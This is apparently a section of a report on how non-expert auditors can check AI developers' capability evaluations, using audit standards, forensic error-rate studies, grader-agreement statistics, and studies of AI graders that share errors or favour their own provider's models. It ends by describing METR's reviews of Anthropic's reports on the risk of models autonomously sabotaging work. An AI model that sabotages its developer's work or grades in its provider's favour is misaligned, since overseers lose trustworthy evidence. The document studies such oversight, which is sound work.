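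A reviewer can use the framework as written or first turn it into a list of controls, which are specific arrangements that are either in place or not. A promise to "test for biological risk before release" might become four controls that a non-expert can check: a dated test plan, a named person responsible for it, results delivered before the release decision, and a signature from someone with the power to delay the release. A third method, rating how well established each process is, takes more judgment.

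Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four types. Structural information describes how the company intends to govern itself, procedural information how it puts those intentions into practice, and operational information what staff really do. Technical information comes from the models and computer systems. The paper then suggests three levels of review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
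|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and domain experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
| Method | Framework as written | Short list of controls | Full list of controls |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

An accounting firm works alone only at the minimalist level, where it would see organisation charts and published policies. Most of the nine steps need logs, grades and transcripts. An accounting firm could do most of that work without a virologist, so a non-expert could carry out a review with much better evidence than the minimalist level provides. The firm would still need a technician to explain what the logs record.

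Reviews may change behaviour as well as detect problems. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and suggest that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves and that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. That false sense of security is most likely when readers take a review of whether a developer followed its framework as evidence that the framework is adequate. For example, a developer can comply fully with a framework that requires one attempt per question, even though one attempt may be too few to show what the model can do.

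### The PIP breast implants

A European medical scandal shows how much a record check can reveal, and how auditors can miss it even when they have the records. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. Under European law, an organisation called a notified body must check a manufacturer before its medical devices can carry the CE safety mark. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. TÜV checked PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*.

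In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with an unapproved gel instead of the approved one, which Nusil supplied. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year that were supposed to contain it. PIP removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, but it did not falsify the records for Nusil gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009.

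An auditor who knew nothing about silicone could have noticed the problem at PIP by comparing the amount of approved gel bought with the number of implants made. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held in 2021 that TÜV should have noticed this "obvious discrepancy". Checking an inventory of test runs against computing logs is the same kind of comparison.

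TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds because its auditors would have had to pick out orders for one gel among many raw materials, work out how much gel each year's implants needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that professional standards called only for periodic audits and samples unless there were signs of a problem.

European law partly supported TÜV. *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) found that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But once there is evidence that a device may break the rules, the body must take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

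French courts disagreed about what TÜV should have done. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision, and the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that several appeal courts reached very different results in 2021.

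In its 2023 ruling on the Aix case, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. The missing gel was a sign of a problem and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed that PIP was using something else. The court annulled the award of damages and sent that part of the case to Lyon, because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002.

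An auditor of AI tests can follow the same advice by asking a cloud provider or grading contractor directly for its records instead of accepting the developer's copies. Surprise visits would be harder to arrange where the developer controls the conditions of access, as in Illinois.

According to a second ruling from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), auditors from TÜV's French company also noticed large and repeated departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation and complaint handling. They recorded these departures but played down their importance and recommended keeping the certificate, while growing steadily closer to PIP. A list of departures is therefore more useful if people outside the audit team can read it.

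The gel comparison would have shown that the implants contained something other than the approved Nusil gel, but not whether that substance was harmful. It also would have worked only because PIP stopped buying Nusil gel. If PIP had bought enough and thrown it away, the figures would have matched.

### New York's hiring-algorithm audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose candidates must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose staff audit government agencies of all kinds, published a review that called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

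The department had reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. A general auditor can check at least independence and posting against the text of a law.

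The department had a formal workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The state auditors also tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An auditor of an AI developer could, with permission from the developer's board, send a test concern through the channel that staff use to report safety problems and see who receives it.

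The 17 cases are weaker evidence than the helpline calls because they are unconfirmed potential violations. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to fully investigate all 17. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including more use of the technology office's expertise. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

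Both reviews of the 32 companies started from posted bias audits. A company could have passed with an independent auditor, complete figures and a prominent web page even if its hiring tool treated some candidates unfairly in a way the required calculations did not measure.

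## Testing the graders when the grades cannot be judged

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. An auditor of the virus test has this problem when the developer's virologist fails an answer that an outside virologist passes. The auditor can tell from the records only that the two marks differ. Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use, and an auditor can apply each to graders.

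### Goldman's five sources

The first source of evidence is the experts' arguments. A novice usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats answering objections as a modest sign of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached speaker can fake it. An auditor could compare two virologists who gave opposite marks in this way, but only if they wrote down their reasons and not just "pass" or "fail".

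The second source is agreement among experts, and the third is appraisal by other experts. Appraisals include formal credentials, because a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that a grader knows virology, but weaker evidence that she can mark AI answers, which may read fluently even when they are wrong.

Experts' interests and biases are often the easiest evidence for a novice to find. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An auditor can ask who pays the graders, whether they hope for more work from the developer, and whether they knew which result the developer wanted. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the other experts the auditor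 might consult have it too.

Goldman thinks the fifth source, an expert's track record, may be the best. A novice can't work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge. Similarly, if a grader marks a laboratory procedure correct and somebody then tries it on a harmless virus, a non-expert can see whether it worked. Few answers get such a trial, and nobody should try the dangerous ones. Goldman points out that jurors can rarely learn an expert witness's record. An auditor is better placed, because they can create one by testing graders.

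### When agreement adds nothing

Suppose a virologist fails 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. She is 8 times as likely to fail a bad answer as a good one, so a fail from her is 8 to 1 evidence that the answer is bad. If a second virologist with the same record fails it independently, the combined evidence is 8 × 8, or 64 to 1. If the second virologist copies the first, the evidence stays at 8 to 1.

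Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to prove that a second grader's agreement adds nothing if he is as likely to follow the first grader when she is wrong as when she is right. When both fail an answer, his mark multiplies the odds that the answer is bad by the chance that he fails a bad answer she has failed, divided by the chance that he fails a good answer she has failed. A copier always follows her, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if he follows her only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether she is right or wrong.

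In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute matters less to an auditor than to a member of the public, because an auditor can find out how each grader reached a grade and can arrange for some graders to work separately. Graders don't have to be fully independent to add evidence. A second grader who reads the first one's reasons and looks hard for flaws adds some, because he might have rejected them. But graders who never speak to each other can still share mistakes if the same person trained them.

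### Three tests an auditor can commission

In blind second marking, another qualified grader marks the same answers without seeing the first marks. For the virus test, the auditor would include all 38 failed answers, mix in some that passed so that the second grader can't guess the original marks, and remove the model's name and total score. Prior knowledge can greatly affect judgment. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers, describes how FBI scientists found that in over 90% of identifications, fingerprint examiners changed the features they had marked on a crime-scene print after seeing an apparent match. Blind marking reveals answers on which competent people disagree, but not mistakes that both graders make.

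The auditor can also mix in answers whose quality is already known, without telling the graders that it has done so. Airport security officials do this when they send bags containing weapons through checkpoints to see whether screeners find them. PCAST recommends similar tests for forensic laboratories because people perform differently when they know they are being tested. The planted answers should be as hard to mark as the real ones. The president of a leading American company that tests forensic examiners told a national commission that "easy tests are favored by the community".

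A grader who makes no mistakes on a few planted answers may still have a high error rate. PCAST notes that an examiner who makes no errors in 10 tests could still have an error rate of 26%. In the virus test, the auditor needs to rule out an error rate of 8 in 70, or 11.4%, because that would lower a true score of 70 to 62. The auditor could rule out that rate with 95% confidence only if the grader passed every one of at least 25 planted good answers. The auditor should plant bad answers too, because a grader who passes everything would make no mistakes on the good ones.

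For the third test, the same grader marks the same answers again some weeks later, in a different order. Suppose ten of the fails become passes and two of the passes become fails. The score rises from 62 to 70, and the developer now needs the extra safeguards. The auditor would not know which set of marks was better, but could report that the result depended on when the answers were marked. The test misses consistent errors, because a grader with a firm but mistaken belief will give the same wrong mark twice.

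An auditor can immediately and cheaply have an AI grader mark the same answers again. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the internal reliability of human and AI ratings, with 1 as a perfect score. Both groups scored above 0.95 when rating how similar two sentences were. On open-ended answers, which are more like those in the virus test, people scored 0.90 and the AI graders 0.68.

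### Cohen's kappa

Two graders will agree on some answers by luck, especially if both fail most of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two graders mark the same 200 answers.

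| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Grader A fails | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They agree on 160 answers, or 80%. Each passes 30% of the answers, so if they marked at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would fail it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Chance alone would give 58% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study, uses this scale but describes its categories as arbitrary.

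The two graders each report a score of 30% but disagree about 40 of the 200 answers, which an auditor who compared only the totals would miss. The final score depends on how the developer treats those 40. It is 20% if an answer needs a pass from both graders and 40% if a pass from either is enough, so the model crosses a 35% threshold only under the second rule. If a third grader settles the disagreements, the model reaches the threshold only if that person passes at least 30 of the 40. An auditor who can't mark any of the answers can still do these calculations and check whether the developer chose its rule before seeing the marks.

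Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers deserve the same mark. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people used a checklist to rate extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.027, because nearly all the responses were the same and chance would have produced almost as much agreement. The same could happen in a safety evaluation where the model almost never does anything dangerous, so the auditor should report the full table of marks alongside kappa.

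### Error-rate studies

Planted answers can show how often one grader is wrong. Researchers test a whole profession the same way in a "black-box" study, in which many examiners judge samples whose true answers the researchers know. The researchers record the examiners' conclusions and ignore their reasoning. PCAST holds that such studies are the only way to find out how reliable a method is when it depends on human judgment.

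PCAST sets conditions for such a study. The samples must resemble those in real cases, and neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. The researchers must fix their plan in advance and have no stake in the result, and other groups should repeat the work. Long experience is no substitute for such a study. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. He assumed that every mistake had come to light, but the FBI's own later studies pointed to roughly one error in several hundred. A developer makes the same assumption if it trusts its graders because nobody has found a mistake in their marking.

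PCAST found only one properly designed study of firearms examiners, who judge from microscopic marks whether a particular gun fired a cartridge. In that study, the Ames Laboratory, a government research centre unconnected with any crime laboratory, gave 218 examiners 15 problems each. Each problem had one questioned cartridge case and three from a known gun. The known gun had fired the questioned case in five problems but not in the other ten, and the examiners were not told this. In 2,178 comparisons where the known gun had not fired the questioned case, the examiners correctly ruled it out 1,421 times, said they could not tell 735 times, and wrongly declared a match 22 times.

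Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. A profession's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to one person's work, so an auditor should test the people who marked the evaluation. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) also found, in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, that a small number of examiners made most of the errors. Their 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, with estimated false-match rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases.

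The design of a study can make examiners look much better than they are. In four earlier studies, the right gun was always among the choices, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest match. Examiners in those studies made about one false match in 5,100 definite answers, compared with one in 66 in the Ames study. Planted answers would have the same weakness if they followed a pattern that graders could work out, such as one good answer to every question.

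PCAST concluded in 2016 that firearms analysis did not meet the council's scientific standard, because it had only one good study behind it. The Department of Justice later rejected the council's criteria, including the claim that only studies of this design can establish error rates. An auditor can use planted answers without settling that dispute. Even if there are other ways to learn how often graders are wrong, the developer must still have used one of them.

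### The dispute over inconclusive answers

The error rate in the Ames study depends heavily on how one treats the 735 times that examiners couldn't tell.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, PCAST's preference | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Include them, but not as errors | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

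PCAST defends its choice with the extreme example of a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Its error rate over all the tests is 1%, but every definite answer it gives is wrong. Since courts mostly hear definite answers, PCAST thinks jurors should learn the error rate for those answers.

Critics object that even this rate lets examiners avoid mistakes by declining to answer hard questions. *A call for open science in forensics* criticises the Ames II firearms study, in which examiners called well over 40% of comparisons inconclusive. An examiner's apparent accuracy depends partly on where they draw the line between a definite and an inconclusive answer. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, defend a study of handwriting examiners against a similar charge. They count inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct answers,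 and they publish several rates calculated in different ways.

Inconclusive answers can also carry information. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* that an inconclusive answer made it more likely that the cartridges came from different guns. Such an answer could therefore help an innocent defendant, and they urge prosecutors to disclose it.

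Suppose the graders in the virus test could have marked answers "unclear" and had done so for eight of the 38 answers they failed. The score would be 62 if unclear answers count as fails, 67 if the developer leaves them out, and 70 if they count as passes. Only the last figure reaches the threshold. An auditor can report all three without knowing how the eight answers should have been graded. If the unclear answers tend to come from the most advanced questions, leaving them out could hide the abilities that matter most.

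*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) separates whether the examiner followed the method from how well the method distinguishes matches from non-matches, two questions that people in this dispute tend to confuse. Checking the records can largely answer the first question for a grader with a written procedure, and planted answers help with the second.

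### AI graders compared with experts

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an AI grader with two safety experts, who independently marked 270 answers as safe or unsafe. The experts' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.69 (kappa). The AI grader matched the human marks on 234 answers (86.7%). In 26 of the other 36, it missed subtle harms that the experts had caught.

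The paper gives the AI grader's miss rate as 9.6% and describes this as one violation in ten. But the 9.6% is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 answers, including the harmless ones. The paper's other figures imply that the experts found about 195 answers harmful, so the AI grader missed about 13% of those. An auditor with no knowledge of AI safety could find this error by asking which answers the percentage was based on.

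*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) reports almost the same level of agreement, 86.5%, between AI graders and three AI safety experts on a sample of 100. The AI graders sometimes gave answers high marks just because they contained safety-related words. The experts marked answers down for burying a crucial warning at the end of a long, otherwise helpful answer. The paper calls its AI graders a dependable substitute for people, which may be fair when comparing many models. That level of agreement would not be enough for the virus test, where the score is only eight points below the threshold. If an AI grader disagreed with the experts on 13 of 100 answers and had wrongly failed at least 11 of those, the true score would be above 70.

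AI graders don't always err in the same direction, so their disagreements with human graders can cancel out in the totals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people judged 136 of 300 answers unsafe and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe. The paper describes the two as closely consistent, but it compares only the totals. The auditor needs the marks for each answer, because these totals are compatible with agreement on anywhere from about 5% to 95% of the answers.

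The reliability of AI graders depends heavily on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that they were more reliable on openly harmful content, such as violence, than on unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. Different graders also often disagreed about the same answer. A dangerous answer in the virus test would probably look more like technical advice than a violent threat, so good results on violent content would be weak evidence that a grader can judge the virus test.

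Even people find some safety criteria harder to apply than others. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (2026), which concerns AI systems in local government, two people agreed almost perfectly about whether answers were toxic but only moderately about "agent safety". The AI grader's marks were broadly similar to theirs, but it tended not to give the lowest rating.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with those of the human examining committee on an exam for Polish legal officials. They gave similar marks for style and language, but GPT-4o gave very high marks for legal reasoning in which the committee had found numerous weaknesses. Although the exam is not a safety test, it shows what can go wrong when an answer calls for deep knowledge. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may do better. An auditor would still want evidence from the grader and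 test in question, because none of these studies gives a correction that works everywhere.

### Panels of AI graders

A developer might answer such doubts by using several AI graders and taking a majority vote, but Goldman's point about independence applies here too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers and measured how often the judges made the same mistakes. From this they calculated an effective number of independent judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five smaller models, ρ was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

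The next table compares panels on a general test and on a set of answers about safety.

| Panel | Judges | Effective number, general test | Effective number, safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller models, each with two prompts | 10 | 3.75 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Six frontier and five smaller models | 11 | 3.83 | 3.11 |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but that did little to make their errors independent. On the general test, each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same mistake nearly eight times as often as would be expected by chance. On the safety test, they averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The effective number measures information, not accuracy, so a panel with a higher number isn't always more accurate. On the general test, the three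 frontier models' majority vote was right more often than the eleven-judge panel's.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for another panel. All nine AI judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. A unanimous verdict from nine AI graders on the nine doubtful virology answers could therefore be mistaken.

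Changing the type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one decision model. They also gave lower marks than the human raters, which would favour the developer in the virus test.

The choice of AI grader can also favour certain companies' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and that some judges significantly overrate models from their own provider. It recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. Overrating would raise the score on the virus test and make the developer more cautious than necessary, but on a test of safeguards, a similar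 error could lead the grader to accept a harmful answer as harmless.

### Where the known answers come from

A non-expert can't supply the known answers. A virologist, for example, could take a harmless procedure that laboratories have used successfully and change one step so that it no longer works, which gives the auditor a good answer and a bad one that look almost the same. If the developer supplies the answers, it can choose easy ones, so the auditor has to find a specialist for at least this part of the work. Choosing a specialist raises its own problems, and the specialist may also make mistakes, as the FrontierMath problem-writers did.

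Reliable graders can also apply a bad rubric. Suppose the rubric for the virus test fails any answer that does not name one brand of growth medium, even though several others work equally well. Two careful graders would fail the same answers, giving a kappa of 1, and would fail them again a month later. Planted answers would not reveal the fault either if the specialist had used the same rubric to decide which were good. The auditor should ask for some planted answers whose quality was established without the rubric, such as procedures that have worked in a laboratory. If every grader fails a procedure that works, the rubric is probably at fault.

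## Hiring specialists to judge the evaluation

An auditor who can't mark virology answers can hire a virologist. Financial auditors often do something similar, because a company's accounts may depend on how much oil lies under a field or how long its pensioners will live, and accountants aren't trained to estimate either. Their professional standards cover how to choose an expert in an unfamiliar field, what to agree with that person and how to check the work. But the auditor must still pick the expert and judge the work without knowing the subject, and the standards only partly solve that problem.

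### ISA 620 and AS 1210

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) amended ISA 620, the international standard on using experts in financial audits, in January 2026. The standard requires the auditor to evaluate an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence is the expert's level of knowledge, and capability is the ability to apply it, which depends on things like time and resources. Objectivity is freedom from bias, conflicts of interest and the influence of others.

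A new paragraph bars the auditor from using the expert's work if the expert lacks competence or capability, or if the auditor can't reduce threats to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that the ban was previously implicit. Some commenters on the draft wanted the board to make clear that auditors could still use safeguards against conflicts of interest, because small firms and some countries have few experts to choose from. The board thought the standard already made this clear enough.

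The American equivalent is *AS 1210*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. It treats a specialist's objectivity as a matter of degree. An auditor may use a specialist who has ties to the company, but must then do extra work to evaluate the specialist's data, assumptions and methods, or hire someone else. This flexibility helps where experts are scarce, but it would help a non-expert auditor of the virus test much less, because that auditor can't evaluate a virologist's methods.

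Neither standard was written for AI tests. The IAASB also amended ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work outside financial statements and would be a closer fit.

Under both standards, the auditor must agree on the work with the expert in advance and evaluate it afterwards. The United Kingdom's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes its own version of the international text, updated in September 2025. According to the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620* (2019), the auditor has sole responsibility for the audit opinion, and using an expert does not reduce it. The auditor may accept the expert's findings as evidence only after following all the steps and finding the work adequate.

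The auditor must also understand the expert's field well enough to set the task and evaluate the result. The FRC suggests learning through courses, conversations with experts and advice from auditors who have done similar work. This requirement resembles Judge Leventhal's view that judges must acquire the technical background a case requires.

### The company's specialist and the auditor's specialist

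The developer hired virologists to write the questions for the virus test. They are the company's specialists, however eminent or honest they are, because their work went into the result under review. An auditor's specialist helps the auditor check that result. Under ISA 620, someone who played a significant role in preparing the information may be unable to serve as the auditor's specialist, because they would be reviewing their own work.

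An auditor can still use the work of a company's specialist as evidence. PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a staff guide, describes an engineer who estimates a company's oil reserves. Much of his pay depends on the company's earnings, and he reports to its chief financial officer. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence from him than from an outside actuary who has many clients and no other connection with the company. A virologist who owns shares in the AI developer and reports to the executive in charge of the release would be more like the engineer than the actuary.

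When a company uses a specialist, the PCAOB expects the auditor to test the company's data and decide whether the important assumptions are reasonable and the methods appropriate. The auditor doesn't have to redo the specialist's work or check every technical detail. In the virus test, a non-expert could test the data by confirming that the graders received complete answers, but judging the assumptions and methods would usually require the auditor's own virologist.

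### A virologist reviews the virus test

The auditor has to find someone with the right speciality. The FRC gives the example of an actuary who knows property insurance but has limited expertise in pensions. Similarly, a virologist who studies how epidemics spread may never have grown a virus. The auditor can ask candidates about their laboratory work, read about their careers and speak to people who have worked with them. *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert*, from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, also lists the ability to explain the work, including its inputs, assumptions and methods, as a sign of competence.

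Capability is easier to check. If each of the 38 failed answers takes half an hour to mark, the virologist needs 19 hours. A famous professor who can spare only one afternoon is competent, but isn't capable because she doesn't have enough time. If the developer forbids note-taking, as Illinois law allows, the job will take longer.

The auditor should assess the virologist's objectivity by asking for a written statement of her financial interests in the developer, any conflicts of interest, and any past or current work for it. IESBA's rules also cover financial interests held by the expert's immediate family and employer. For audits of companies of wide public interest, the rules also cover gifts, loans, positions held at the company, and public statements advocating for it. A virologist who helped the developer design an earlier version of the test might be reviewing her own ideas, even if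 she has no money at stake.

The auditor and the virologist should then agree on the work in writing. The virologist might re-mark all 38 failed answers and some of the passes without seeing the original marks, give a reason for each mark, and report separately on whether the rubric is sound. The agreement should state who will check that the answers are complete, how she will protect hazardous material, and whether the auditor may describe her findings in the audit report. It should not require her to judge whether the model is safe, because that also depends on elicitation, which is outside her field.

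Suppose the specialist reports that seven of the failed answers should have passed, that two more are borderline, and that the developer's conclusion still stands. The score rises from 62 to 69, one point below the threshold. An auditor who knows no virology can see that her conclusion holds only if both borderline answers fail. The auditor can ask what makes them borderline, whether a published laboratory method supports them, and whether she passed similar answers elsewhere.

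If her reasons don't settle the matter, the FRC's standard allows for more work by the same expert or a discussion with another one. If the auditor still can't resolve it, the evidence is insufficient and the report may need a modified opinion, meaning one with a stated reservation. The auditor can't avoid this by pointing out that an expert approved the test.

Under the FRC's standard for financial audits, an auditor who gives a clean opinion must not mention the expert unless the law requires it, presumably so that readers don't think the expert shares responsibility. This rule would suit AI audits badly, because readers need to know whether anyone on the team could understand the answers. The Illinois requirement to list the people who took part is more useful.

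### Choosing an expert without being one

If the auditor hired a second virologist to check whether the first was any good, the auditor would then have to judge the second, and might want a third to help with that. Philosophers call this kind of endless chain a regress.

IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), a set of staff answers to common questions, says that accountants do not have to hire another expert to assess the one they plan to use, even if the subject is highly complex. They should instead use professional judgment and consider whether a reasonable and informed third party would be likely to reach the same conclusion. This hypothetical third party has the relevant knowledge and experience, so an auditor without technical expertise has to guess what a better-informed person would think.

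IESBA's staff also acknowledge that an emerging field may have no professional standards or bodies and few experts with a public reputation. Virology has such standards, bodies and experts, but much of frontier AI testing does not. An auditor will therefore find it easier to choose a virologist to mark the answers than a testing specialist to judge whether one attempt per question was enough.

An accountant who can't determine whether an expert is fit for the work can't use that expert's work. For a new kind of AI test, a strict auditor might find no expert who is clearly fit, and would then have to report that part of the test as unreviewed. IESBA's rules let an expert start before the accountant has finished these checks, for example to meet a tight deadline, but the accountant may then feel pressed to accept work that is already well advanced. A developer with a release date would have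 a strong reason to apply that pressure.

The auditor can partly reduce the guesswork in choosing a specialist by checking signs that need no technical knowledge, such as the track records and interests on Goldman's list. The auditor can also ask the virologist to mark planted answers, like those used to test graders. If a laboratory experiment has established the quality of those answers, the auditor can see whether she marked them correctly without another expert's opinion, which ends the regress.

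Hiring two specialists separately also helps. Suppose one in five virologists who look suitable on paper would do the job badly. If the auditor chooses two independently, the chance that both are bad is 4%, compared with 20% for a single hire. There is also a 32% chance that exactly one is bad. The two will then probably disagree, so the auditor will know that something is wrong, but not who is right. Hiring two helps less if the developer suggested both names.

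An accrediting body could assess specialists once on behalf of many auditors, and it could employ experts to do this properly, which might be too expensive for a single audit. The auditor would then have to trust the accrediting body, but examining one body's methods and record would be easier than assessing every virologist from scratch.

### What inspectors find in financial audits

PCAOB inspectors check how firms carry out audits, and the board's 2025 staff guide lists mistakes they have seen auditors make with specialists. Some auditors put a report from the company's specialist in the audit file without evaluating it. Others did not bring in a specialist for an area they lacked the knowledge to test.

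Some auditors made another mistake that is harder to notice. They tested the financial data that a company gave its specialist and learned about the specialist's methods, but ignored important non-financial data, such as the geological data behind an estimate of oil reserves or the employee records behind a pension calculation. An auditor of the virus test could make the same mistake by carefully recalculating the score without checking whether the virologist received the full answers. If the developer's software had cut off long answers, the virologist might be right to fail the text she saw, but that text would not be what the model wrote.

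Inspectors also found auditors who overlooked information that contradicted the specialist's report, some of it in the company's annual filings. A non-expert can avoid this by comparing the specialist's report with everything else the developer has published about the model.

The PCAOB's staff don't say how often these examples occur, so we can't tell from them how well most auditors handle specialists. But the examples show that professional auditors sometimes defer to specialists without checking them, even when the auditors have detailed rules and a regulator. AI auditors don't yet have comparable rules or inspections.

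### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Experts outside Anthropic have reviewed its arguments about risk several times. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own staff, whom an auditor would call the company's specialists.

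For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR had more access than in any of its previous evaluations, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, again with an unredacted copy and other material from Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly but that more analysis would improve the report in some places. It assessed the rigour of Anthropic's reasoning separately. An accountant could not make these judgments about whether the evidence supports the conclusion without help.

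METR (2026) later reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR specialises in testing AI models, so an auditor relying on its review would need to ask who had assessed the claim for sciences such as biology and chemistry.

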